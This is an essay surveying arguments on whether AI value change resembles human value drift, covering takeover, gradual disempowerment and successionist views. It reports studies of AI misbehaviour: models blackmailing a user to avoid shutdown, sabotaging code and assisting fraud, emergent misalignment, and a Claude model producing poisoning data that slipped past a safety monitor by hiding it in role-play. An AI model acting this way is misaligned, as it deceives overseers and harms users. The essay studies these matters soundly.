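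The plan works only if the agent, or its successors, still love poetry when the time comes. Making sure they do takes resources. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the checks, try riskier designs and send copies anywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that careful agents spend 2% of their resources in each generation on checking their successors. After 100 generations they will have about 13% as much as agents who never checked, and after 500 generations almost nothing. If technology cuts the spending to 0.01%, they will still have about 95% as much after 500 generations.

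Assadi gives some reasons to expect that keeping an AI's goals stable would require little sacrifice. AIs need not age or die, error correction can preserve complicated information, and people may be able to reset a system whose goals have shifted. Bostrom agrees that copying can be almost perfect, but he expects the effects of growth and learning to be much harder to control.

The parity claim depends partly on whether values stay coupled to competition. If they do, the same pressures will act on AIs and on our descendants, and the two may end up wanting similar things whichever starts out in charge. Paperclippers would also be less likely, because an agent that insisted on preserving exactly one goal in its successors would be at a disadvantage. If values decouple from competition, whatever the dominant agents want at that moment could last indefinitely. Centuries of human drift would then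 be a poor guide to what an AI takeover would do, and it would matter enormously whose values were in place when drift stopped.

### Losing influence without a hostile AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the worry about competition to AIs that improve steadily and never plot against anyone. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to run. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and those that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

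If AIs can do all this work better, these ties weaken. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Strengthening one tie can also weaken another. For example, if governments tax AI companies and support everyone from the proceeds, citizens will depend on a state that no longer needs them. People might stay rich while losing influence, like the eudaemonic agents whose competitors leave them in peace, or they might become unable to afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if each AI followed its instructions.

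Their argument only partly supports the view that human drift is itself a catastrophe. Like Bostrom, they blame competition, and they say plainly that human societies have produced abhorrent results without AI. But they also think the need for human participation has always limited the damage, and that AI could remove this limit. This relevant difference between AI and ordinary human drift counts against the parity claim. Someone could accept their whole argument and still be calm about a future without AI.

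The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. In them, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights back. He adopts the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Beliefs about the future can also change it, as when customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He therefore expects that people who see very powerful AI coming may cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

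Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička concludes that such scenarios are unlikely to happen as written, and he is probably right that events will be less smooth. But people could resist and still lose control, just as hunter-gatherers fought farmers for their land and mostly lost. To keep people in charge, resistance to AI would have to produce something lasting, such as an agreement that competitors could not profitably break.

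### Whether humanity has ever had control

Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, thinks the history of farming gives us reason to doubt that humanity has any control of the future to lose. He suggests replacing the fear of "losing control" with clearer ones: even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things for good. These can happen separately. The characters in *The Matrix*, who live in a simulation run by machines, may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less over their own lives. All of these things could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. The Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, for example, failed for political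 reasons that better engineering would not have fixed.

One reader replied that a misaligned AI could destroy humanity's *potential* to control its future, and people can lose a potential they have never used. Another reader thought AI might be both the first and last chance to take control, because AI will determine the future either way. This claim is bolder and so less likely to be true, but that reader thought it important enough that people might reasonably act as if it were true. It depends on decoupling, because if competition continues to change values after AI takes over, whatever we settle now may not stay settled.

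Bostrom can accept Garfinkel's history, since he never assumed that anyone was directing events. He thinks much of our past progress may have been luck, and that we should not count on staying lucky. Garfinkel also remarks that missing the chance to take control is bad only if the people who took it would choose something better than the default. This is harder for Bostrom to answer, because a singleton run by the wrong people could be worse than competition.

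### What control over later generations would amount to

Even if the right people controlled how human values change, they would be deciding what billions of others want. C. S. Lewis imagined such rulers in *The Abolition of Man* and called them "conditioners". He thought that every new power over nature also gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. A generation that could fix the values of all its successors might leave them wonderful machines, but it would already have decided how those machines would be used. Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they passed on a moral law that also bound them. He compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and compared conditioners who believed in no such law to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

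Carlsmith takes Lewis's argument seriously because people who succeed in aligning AI could end up in the conditioners' position. But he thinks Lewis fails to distinguish between very different uses of power. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy. This is different from breaking into an existing Alice's house and rewiring her brain. Bob is glad to exist, and he makes his own choices even though you could predict them. Everyone's values have causes, and having a person among those causes doesn't make Bob less free.

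This is a good answer to the claim that shaping future values is always a kind of enslavement, but, as Carlsmith recognises, it does not make all such shaping acceptable. A dictator could fill the future with happy, loyal copies of himself without changing anyone's existing values. Small children fall between Alice and Bob, since they do not yet have settled values for their parents to respect or override. Training an AI may be closer to rewriting Alice, because engineers repeatedly adjust a system that might already have its own aims.

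A singleton that taxed outsourcing would mainly influence which kinds of beings came to exist, and in that respect it would resemble the choice of Bob. But it would also restrict existing ems who wanted to outsource, and they could complain with some justification that it was sacrificing their plans for someone else's idea of a good life.

If people today declined to choose the values of later generations, natural selection, accident and other people would shape those values instead, and Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer these influences. Nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps as well as human kindness. He still thinks humanity is nowhere near ready to make irrevocable choices about its future, and wants it to become much wiser first, through a fair and inclusive process. But if Bostrom is right about competition, somebody would have to restrain competition while humanity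 grew wiser, and that would already take a good deal of control.

### Whether aligning AI would only delay the loss

If the people who expect drift to destroy everything we value are right, a world with well-aligned AI will lose the same things as a world with misaligned AI, only later. Some participants in online discussions conclude that alignment is worth much less than its advocates think. On this view, alignment could still be very important, but it would not save the 10⁵⁰ future lives sometimes cited in arguments for it.

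Suppose the long-run future is worth 100 if our values survive and nothing if they don't, and that work on alignment makes an AI catastrophe 10 percentage points less likely. The work is then worth 10 if drift is harmless, but only 1 if drift has a 90% chance of destroying the future's value later anyway.

That calculation leaves out everything that happens before the loss. Drift might take thousands of years, and a few thousand years of good lives would be worth a great deal, especially to the people alive now.

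It also assumes that alignment has no effect on drift. AIs that shared our values and held most of the world's computing power and weapons could intervene when a rival or human culture drifted too far. If they cut the chance of ruinous drift from 90% to 45%, alignment work would be worth 5.5. Aligned AI might even be the only practical way to run a lasting singleton.

Whether the AIs would step in depends on what their makers had aligned them with. An AI aligned with whatever people want at the time would help them change, and might also influence what they want. A majority could approve of every step and still end up with values that everyone alive today would reject. An AI that held people to the values of its first users would prevent this, but only by creating the locked-in civilisation that Yudkowsky and Soares call dystopian. An AI could instead allow the changes that earlier generations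 would accept on reflection, if anyone can work out which those are. People who think drift would be a catastrophe can therefore still make alignment a priority, but they have to say what an aligned AI should do when later generations ask it to help them change their values.

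## The view that AIs differ from descendants in ways that matter

Both reductios assume that AI value change and human value drift are alike in the ways that matter, so neither works against people who reject this parity claim. They can fear AIs without fearing their great-grandchildren, and accept their great-grandchildren's values without accepting a paperclipper's. But they have to say what the difference is and why it matters.

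### A small region in a large space

The usual answer starts from what humans have in common. *Mind design space*, a LessWrong article, points out that a human stranger almost certainly feels happiness and anger, has the usual senses and speaks a language. These traits come from pressures on her ancestors, which an AI's history need not include.

In a June 2008 post, which *[SEQ RERUN] The Psychological Unity of Humankind* summarises, Yudkowsky argued that human brains are nearly identical because humans reproduce sexually. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If part of the brain needed ten genes, and half the population carried each of them, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Such a part can therefore become established only if nearly everyone has nearly all of its genes.

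On this view, human values have always varied within limits set by the human brain, but engineers who build an AI do not face those limits. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes everyone who has ever lived as one tiny dot in the space of possible minds. It warns against imagining AIs as a tribe across the river with peculiar customs, because "AI" covers every possible mind outside that dot.

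In a lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith (2024) explained why minds outside the dot could want almost anything. Suppose one part of a mind classifies situations and another motivates it to bring some of them about. An engineer could connect the motivating part to any class of situation. Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct the result. A paperclipper that reflected on its values might wonder whether a bent piece of metal counts as a paperclip, but it would have no reason to start caring about people.

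We cannot infer from the size of this space where in it engineers will end up. There are about 10¹⁴³¹ ways to fill 1,000 positions with letters and spaces, almost all of them gibberish. Novels are still readable because novelists do not choose letters at random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar objection in a conversation with Hanson that Lantz paraphrases. Aaronson did not know what it would mean to pick a random point in the space of values, and thought the values that matter are the ones the AIs we build are likely to have. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope expects AIs to occupy a small corner of the space too, since they learn mostly from text that humans wrote.

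The argument from the space of minds is also a problem for pessimists. Arbital notes that because the space is so large, a claim about every possible AI is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. This applies to "any superintelligence would kill us" as much as to "any superintelligence would love music".

The argument does establish that if AIs resemble us, something must cause the resemblance. Humans resemble each other because their brains share a structure, but for AIs the cause would have to be training. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thinks training is not enough. The commenter argues that bringing up children usually works because the structure of the brain constrains what a child learns, so the same upbringing would work only on an AI with a very brainlike design. Another commenter replies that imitation already seems to be working for language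 models, even if the comparison with children is poor.

It is less certain that the human brain will keep our descendants' values within a small region. In his 2025 review, Hanson responds to the claim that humans are much less pliable than AIs by arguing that culture makes humans quite pliable too. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore human value drift because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. The argument from sexual reproduction covers only descendants who still get their brains that way, so it would not cover people who had redesigned their own genes or heavily edited brain emulations.

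### Mowshowitz and ancient China

Defending the idea of a safe human region, Mowshowitz told Hanson in 2023 that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz would not be very happy about it, because those are not his values. He would accept most other past civilisations too, though perhaps not all. Hanson asked whether he was inferring that random futures must be good because random pasts were. Mowshowitz said no and attributed his view to the way biological humans function.

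Asking whether we could be content with a galaxy run on the values of 2000 BC has an advantage over asking whether we like the changes that led to the present. We judge those changes by the values that resulted from them, so it is unsurprising that we approve. Nobody now has the values of 2000 BC, so if we could be content with that galaxy, human values can apparently differ a good deal from ours without becoming worthless to us.

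But Mowshowitz can't know much about the values in his example, since the oldest surviving Chinese writing dates from about 750 years later. His confidence must come from a general belief about people, which Hanson disputes. The test also covers only four thousand years, during which nobody could alter a human brain by design, so it gives more reason for calm about the next few dozen generations than about the next hundred thousand years.

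Hanson answered that our AIs would at least be more like us than an alien species' AIs would be. When evolution could settle on more than one outcome, he argued, the starting point has a lasting effect. Cities stay where their founders put them, and programmers go on using old languages. AIs might inherit a preference for democracy over autocracy in the same way. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knows how to pass such things on to AIs, and that if we do it badly, our AIs may be no more like us than the aliens' AIs.

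A legacy can also survive without preserving anything we care about. For example, a city could stay on the same river for ten thousand years after its last musician died. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Hanson's hope that competition will produce a complex and varied world. He asks whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than paperclips.

Hanson accepted Mowshowitz's summary of his position, that it is easy to get near-future AIs to behave well enough but impossible to guarantee that they will never change radically. Both men therefore think AIs could eventually become very strange, but they disagree about what would happen without AI. Talking to Aaronson, Hanson said that people who fear AI must believe that AIs would leave the region we value, while some core would keep our descendants inside it whatever technology they used.

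To support the idea of such a core, Aaronson imagined Plato arriving in the modern world, disoriented at first but perhaps finding it ordinary after ten years. Hanson replied that many people would expect this only because Plato is human, and would expect other minds to drift away. But he thought AIs might stay close to us too, because they would start where we are now.

### Whether fear of AIs is prejudice

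Hanson thinks that people who fear AIs "other" them, treating them as outsiders much as people have treated foreigners. Carlsmith reconstructs the charge as follows:

1. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to kill everyone, overthrow governments and steal, and likelier to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
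3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards our own group.

The argument depends on line 2. Carlsmith finds Hanson's claim that AIs will resemble us "under-argued", since fitting an AI to a human job need not give it human values. Unless Hanson can support that claim, people may fear AIs more than humans because they have better reasons to fear AIs.

Treating someone differently because they are different is not always prejudice. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who likes murdering people, so you may reasonably want to keep power away from him. People who condemn racism usually point to something its victims share with everyone else, such as being persons, and that kind of argument still excludes things that lack the shared trait. We need to explain why we may eat apples but not babies, and why a toy that can say a candidate's name should not get a vote. Carlsmith also warns that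 people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for murderous ones.

He finds Hanson's claim about future humans more interesting, but it does not support Hanson's conclusion. If our descendants turned out bad, that would give us no new reason to tolerate AIs, as Carlsmith's argument for more control over human drift implies. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. We are, but almost everybody is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we had not interfered.

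A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If they would, human drift has been fairly benign so far, and Hanson would have to show that whatever made it benign will also work in AIs. If they would still be horrified after learning everything we could tell them, as Hanson's doubts about the influence of reason suggest, their failure to control us was a loss by their own standards. Following their example could then bring us a future that horrifies us too. Carlsmith suspects Hanson overestimates their horror.

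### Differences that would justify different treatment

Anyone who rejects parity can find plenty of differences between an AI and a great-grandchild. To justify fearing only the AI, a difference has to meet three requirements:

- It must matter morally. AIs have no fingerprints, but nobody should care.
- It must separate AIs from descendants, including remote ones whose values have drifted a long way.
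- People must have a reason to care about it apart from the verdict they want. Someone who had never cared whether minds were biological until they needed an objection to AIs would fail here.

AIs and descendants clearly differ in *origin*, since engineers build AIs and parents do not build children. But it is hard to see why this should matter in itself. Carlsmith points out that people such as Yudkowsky do not mind that AIs run on silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can be happy. If origin is no reason to fear AIs, Hanson can't use it as a reason to trust them either, as he did when he told Mowshowitz that he did not care much about failing to control what AIs do in the distant future, because they would be his descendants.

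Aaronson suggested that the speed of change matters more. He thought people can accept a 1% change in each generation but not a sudden takeover, partly because they would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them. But slow drift can eventually change values just as much. If the 1% changes never cancelled each other out, about 37% of the original values would remain after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Hanson also sees no reason to measure the change in years rather than by the events that the creatures involved live through. That may be right for the AIs, but if they lived through a thousand years of events in one of our years, people would still have only that year to object.

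*Consciousness* clearly matters, and people cared about it long before they worried about AI. One commenter on the Hanson–Grace conversation would judge value change by whether the new beings can feel joy and suffering, and fears that an AI might sacrifice human happiness for something that improves nobody's experience, but admits that we know very little about what AIs feel. If AIs turn out to be conscious, this difference disappears. Human ancestry doesn't guarantee consciousness either, since Bostrom's mindless outsourcers descend from humans. Someone who cares about consciousness should therefore judge a future by whether anyone in it is conscious, which may not depend on whether its inhabitants are AIs or our descendants.

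Most of these writers rely on shared psychology. It could matter because beings with minds like ours are more likely to reach conclusions we would accept on reflection, and there are independent biological reasons to expect it among humans. But it may not distinguish AIs from all descendants, since descendants with redesigned brains may not share the psychology that those with ordinary brains do. Carlsmith adds that writers on AI risk tend to assume that humans would agree with one another on reflection far more than AIs would agree with humans. He has not heard an argument for this and considers it an open question.

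*Willingness to kill one's predecessors* is the strongest of the proposed differences. Remote descendants cannot kill us, because we will already be dead, but AIs might gain power while we are alive, and we need no special principle to object to being killed. The argument does not assume that humans are peaceful, since human newcomers have often killed the people who were there before them. This difference justifies fearing for people now living, but it does not show that the long-run future would be worse under AIs, and it would disappear if AIs were reliably unwilling to kill.

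That unwillingness might not require human-like values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends mostly on AIs rejecting opportunities to go rogue, and that they could do so from motives quite unlike ours. An AI that never seized power could still have very strange ideas about what makes a galaxy good. So engineers could remove the clearest difference between AIs and descendants without making AI values any more human.

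A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks the danger of AIs killing people is smaller than most suppose, because AIs would not naturally act as a group. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might likewise have conflicting interests, and any AI that planned a violent takeover would risk exposure each time it told another AI. Someone replied that the result might be much the same for us even if the AIs never united, unless many of them were reliably aligned, just as hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers who never formed a single army.

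### What current models show

Many people offered Mowshowitz's choice today would probably prefer a galaxy with the values that chatbots express to one with the values of China in 2000 BC. Chatbots condemn slavery and recommend kindness because they learned from writing by people who do. This favours Hanson's view, since a process that could have given AIs any values has produced systems that talk like educated people of the early twenty-first century.

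In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi) thinks one reviewer of the book concludes far too much from how well behaved current models seem. But he thinks alignment is less difficult than Yudkowsky and Soares do, for reasons related to arguments that AIs have already learned human values. An AI can understand what people value without caring about it, as a swindler can, so researchers have to look at what models do as well as what they say.

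A model's leanings sometimes affect answers that should be neutral. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment boom was to end in a crash. Claude gave lower probabilities when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, its maker, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Humans are also biased by loyalty to their employers, so Hanson could count this bias as inherited, though most people did not hope to pass it on.

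Other experiments change a model's values and observe how far the change spreads. In the best-known experiment, summarised in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. After training on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear in a control model trained on the same kind of code when users requested it for a security class, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself.

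These results support both sides. A programmer who does careless work for a month does not usually start to favour slavery, so models seem to be more pliable than people, which Hanson had doubted. But the models did not acquire an alien goal such as making paperclips. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that Wang and colleagues looked inside affected models and found that the best predictor of emergent misalignment was a feature corresponding to a "toxic persona". The training had apparently made the models more like a kind of villain that people would recognise. If so, their values changed a lot but stayed within or close to the range of human values, which includes the values of many people nobody would want in charge.

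*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could cause this kind of damage without alerting a safety check. The researchers asked a Claude model to produce training examples that would corrupt a small research model, and showed it the monitor it had to get past, which resembled the ones Anthropic uses for its products. Claude could practise against the monitor without limit and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage, and the monitor is only one of several defences, so the result does not show how often such data would occur by accident. It does show that data can look harmless to a monitor and still make a model behave harmfully.

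Pliability also makes AIs easier to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Evans thinks that good behaviour trained in one narrow area may spread to others as well, which would be emergent alignment.

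Some fixes for bad AI behaviour may be less effective than tests suggest. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research, reports that three remedies for emergent misalignment worked on the standard test, but the bad behaviour returned when prompts resembled the original training. It also describes groups of AI agents that did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents running the same model. Hanson expects AIs to learn our values by working in firms, so it is a problem for his view if putting them in organisations makes their conduct worse, although large companies may affect people in the same way.

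Capable models also still misbehave when they act on their own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In the previous year's experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Humans do these things too, so the cases are stronger evidence against trusting AIs with power than against Hanson's claim that AIs resemble us.

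### Successors many steps later

These experiments all study models that people designed and trained recently. Hanson and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about much later AIs, which earlier AIs may have designed. Good behaviour in today's models could rule out the claim that training never produces anything like human values, but it could not show that those values would survive many redesigns.

Researchers have barely begun to study even short sequences of changes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* did not test whether its improvements on the ten failures last through extensive further training on other tasks. *An Emergent Mirage* notes that most studies move a model only once, from aligned to misaligned, and that hardly anyone has explored what happens when training moves it back and forth between the two.

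People could check each generation of AIs before letting it build the next, but they might have to rely on AIs for much of this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AIs doing research may share weights, training methods and data, and so make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, all three may miss one in ten. If each generation also has to judge whether its successor can be trusted to assess the one after that, a shared blind spot could persist for many generations.

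Hanson could fairly reply that nobody has run this experiment on humans either. He told Aaronson that it is unfair to compare the strangest far-future AIs with today's humans, and that we should compare near-term AIs with ourselves and distant AIs with equally distant humans. No study has observed far-future AIs or far-future humans.

We have more evidence about how human values change, though. Thousands of cultures have come and gone, and if Mowshowitz is right, we could live with the values of most of them. AIs that can hold a conversation about values have existed for only a few years, and people have supervised them throughout. This is a reason to be more careful with AIs for now, even if the two kinds of value change later prove to be alike. The same reason would apply to descendants who had redesigned their brains, since none have existed yet.

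## Whether accepting drift means accepting any AI successor

According to the second reductio, people who accept human value drift cannot object to any AI successor, not even a paperclipper. If so, we would expect some of them to accept any successor. The most likely to do so are supporters of *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humanity. Almost all successionists set some condition on the successor, although a few of the conditions are so weak that a paperclipper might meet them.

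### The people who ask least of a successor

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on, because AIs have learned from human writing.

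Even he gave a reason, and it works as a condition because it rules out a successor that had learned nothing from us. But it rules out little else, since an AI could read everything humans have ever written and use what it learned to make paperclips.

Sutton has been promoting succession since at least 2023, when Import AI (2023) summed up his message as "Us THEN The Machines". At a panel in Toronto that year he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AIs autonomy one day, as Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons to think that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over:

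1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

At most, this shows that succession will happen. Sutton agreed that the result could be good or bad, but he encouraged people to feel positive about it. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or strangers to be horrified by.

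Patel objected that kinship is not enough, since Nazis were human and we would not want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted.

Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary, so he did not accept just any change. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes a similar ideal from another of his talks, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Like Hanson's reliance on law, this limits how successors may behave but not what they may want. It is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's earlier question about whether it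 would be "so bad" if AIs killed us all, because almost no one would consent to that.

Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of an AI company, would give unaligned AIs some control of the future. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes an essay in which Barnett and two colleagues argue that our only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it. Barnett compares unaligned AIs to children, whom he would also give some control even though they may not share his exact values. This applies the parity claim to the AIs that people fear. But he expects those AIs to be conscious, to share human social and moral concepts, and to pursue their goals mostly by working and trading within the law, which would not describe an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips.

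### Growth and consciousness

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy. They count life and intelligence among these arrangements and argue that we should help the process along. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether future intelligence runs on brains or computers.

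Their stated aim is a larger and more intelligent civilisation. A paperclipper that kept getting smarter as it spread across the galaxy would seem to achieve it. Jezos and bayeslord consider whether future intelligences might be "zombies" that feel nothing, but say this is no cause for worry because evolution would favour conscious minds. They would not need this answer if they thought growth alone was enough. A commenter who has followed Jezos's arguments also reports that he expects AIs to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience.

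So they seem to care about consciousness but rely on competition to provide it, and they give no evidence that it will. Competition could instead eliminate consciousness, as with Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, if modules that feel nothing turn out to be cheaper. One reader of the *Notes* also questioned whether physics can tell us what to want, imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil.

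Faggella makes consciousness an explicit part of his case. He told the symposium that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, which he described as the capacity for experience and moral value, and that humanity is a torch carrying this flame. He asked whether we shouldn't let AIs carry it if they could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that we cannot imagine. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks guests how to define a worthy successor, so he treats the exact standard as unsettled. Carlsmith's answer in one episode was a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

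An unfeeling paperclipper fails Faggella's test. One that felt ecstasy over every paperclip would pass the part about experience, but whether it passed the part about moral value would depend on what he means by moral value. Many people who find the unfeeling paperclipper horrifying would be less sure about the ecstatic one because it would enjoy what it made, though they might still think it had wasted the galaxy.

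### Better lives than ours

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument for replacing humanity. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as cruelty and ageing.
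3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do.
5. So we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller supports the third premise with a duty that most people already accept, the duty not to harm future generations. It is wrong to overheat the planet for a small gain, even if the people who suffer would never have been born under a different policy. We cannot say that the policy made them worse off, so the duty must be to avoid choosing a future with less well-being when a better one is available. But avoiding the worse future means choosing the better one, so Shiller sees no good way to accept a duty not to harm future generations while denying a duty to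 benefit them.

His condition is that the successors must have significantly better lives than ours, and that nobody may force the change on people now alive or ask anyone to commit suicide. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He says he is not claiming that anyone should lose the right to have children, and he would allow a few small human communities to continue for the sake of diversity. A paperclipper would fail to meet this condition, and so would an AI that killed us to make room for happier beings.

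Critics have suggested improving humans instead. Shiller replies that designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and land. He also acknowledges that sceptics can read his argument as a reductio of its assumptions.

People can accept value drift without welcoming AI successors, and vice versa. Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, accepts very gradual change in humanity but still opposes replacing it. Shiller compares how well two populations would live and never appeals to value drift, so he could make the same argument even if human values had stayed fixed.

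### Moral reflection

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) explicitly uses value drift to defend letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, though humans could keep control of the solar system. Critics worry that such AIs would develop alien values. The blogger replies that future values will either stay roughly as they are or drift. Keeping them as they are would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. If they drift, they will become alien anyway, so alien values are no special objection to putting AIs in charge.

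Although this sounds like the tolerance criticized in the second reductio, Bentham's Bulldog says it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control of the world, and lists several requirements for a handover. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. They must be good at moral philosophy and willing to revise their values for good reasons, but otherwise have stable preferences. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and must first have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company.

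Bentham's Bulldog also thinks undirected drift would be terrible. They guess that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one run on the correct view, if there is one, and that an undirected future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On those figures, undirected drift would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value, whether humans or AIs were in charge. They therefore accept very little drift and treat it as something to steer.

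The figures are guesses, and they depend on the assumption that almost all the value lies in getting difficult moral questions exactly right. Even a reader who rejects that assumption can see that it's possible to call drift inevitable and still be very particular about successors.

### Continuity with us

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he said they were built "in our image and likeness" and would be ourselves in a more potent form. Hanson borrowed the phrase "mind children" for his Quillette article. Moravec and Hanson both find AIs acceptable because AIs come from us and take after us.

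How many successors this rules out depends on how much of us they must keep. If keeping some of our knowledge is enough, even a paperclipper qualifies, because it would inherit our metallurgy. The philosopher John Danaher sets a higher standard in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. A paperclipper that filled the galaxy with automatic factories would not meet this standard, because there would be no human-like lives in it.

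Hanson expects AI values to be continuous with ours mainly at the start. His article's subtitle calls for freeing our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become", so AIs that began with our love of music could give it up later. He might accept each later change because it was small, but then he would need to say whether enough small changes could make anything acceptable.

### The argument from small steps

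Jezos and bayeslord observe that if every species among our ancestors had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree, we would not exist. One could turn this kind of thought into a general argument for tolerance:

1. The change in values from each generation to the next has so far been acceptable.
2. If a change of that size is acceptable at one point, it is acceptable at every later point.
3. Enough changes of that size can lead from our values to any values whatever.
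4. So any values whatever are acceptable in a successor.

This resembles an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so it seems that even a single grain must be a heap.

The argument gets some of its appeal from an ambiguity in the word "acceptable", which can describe either each generation's change in values or the total change. Parents may accept their children's values, and those children may accept their own children's values, but the grandparents might still be appalled by their grandchildren's.

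We could remove the ambiguity by judging every step by our own present values, but then small losses add up. If values change by 1% in every generation, hardly any of the original ones are left after 500 generations. Someone who tolerates one generation's loss has not agreed to lose nearly everything. They might accept a total loss of at most a fifth. They would then reject the second premise, because they would not accept the change that takes the total past a fifth, even though they accepted an equally large change at the beginning.

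Hanson would ask why the limit should be a fifth and not a quarter, just as he asked where we should stop between one song and all music. There may be no good answer, but a vague boundary still leaves clear cases on both sides. Nobody becomes an adult at a particular moment, yet a five-year-old is a child whatever age a country picks for adulthood. The paperclipper is just as clearly an unacceptable successor.

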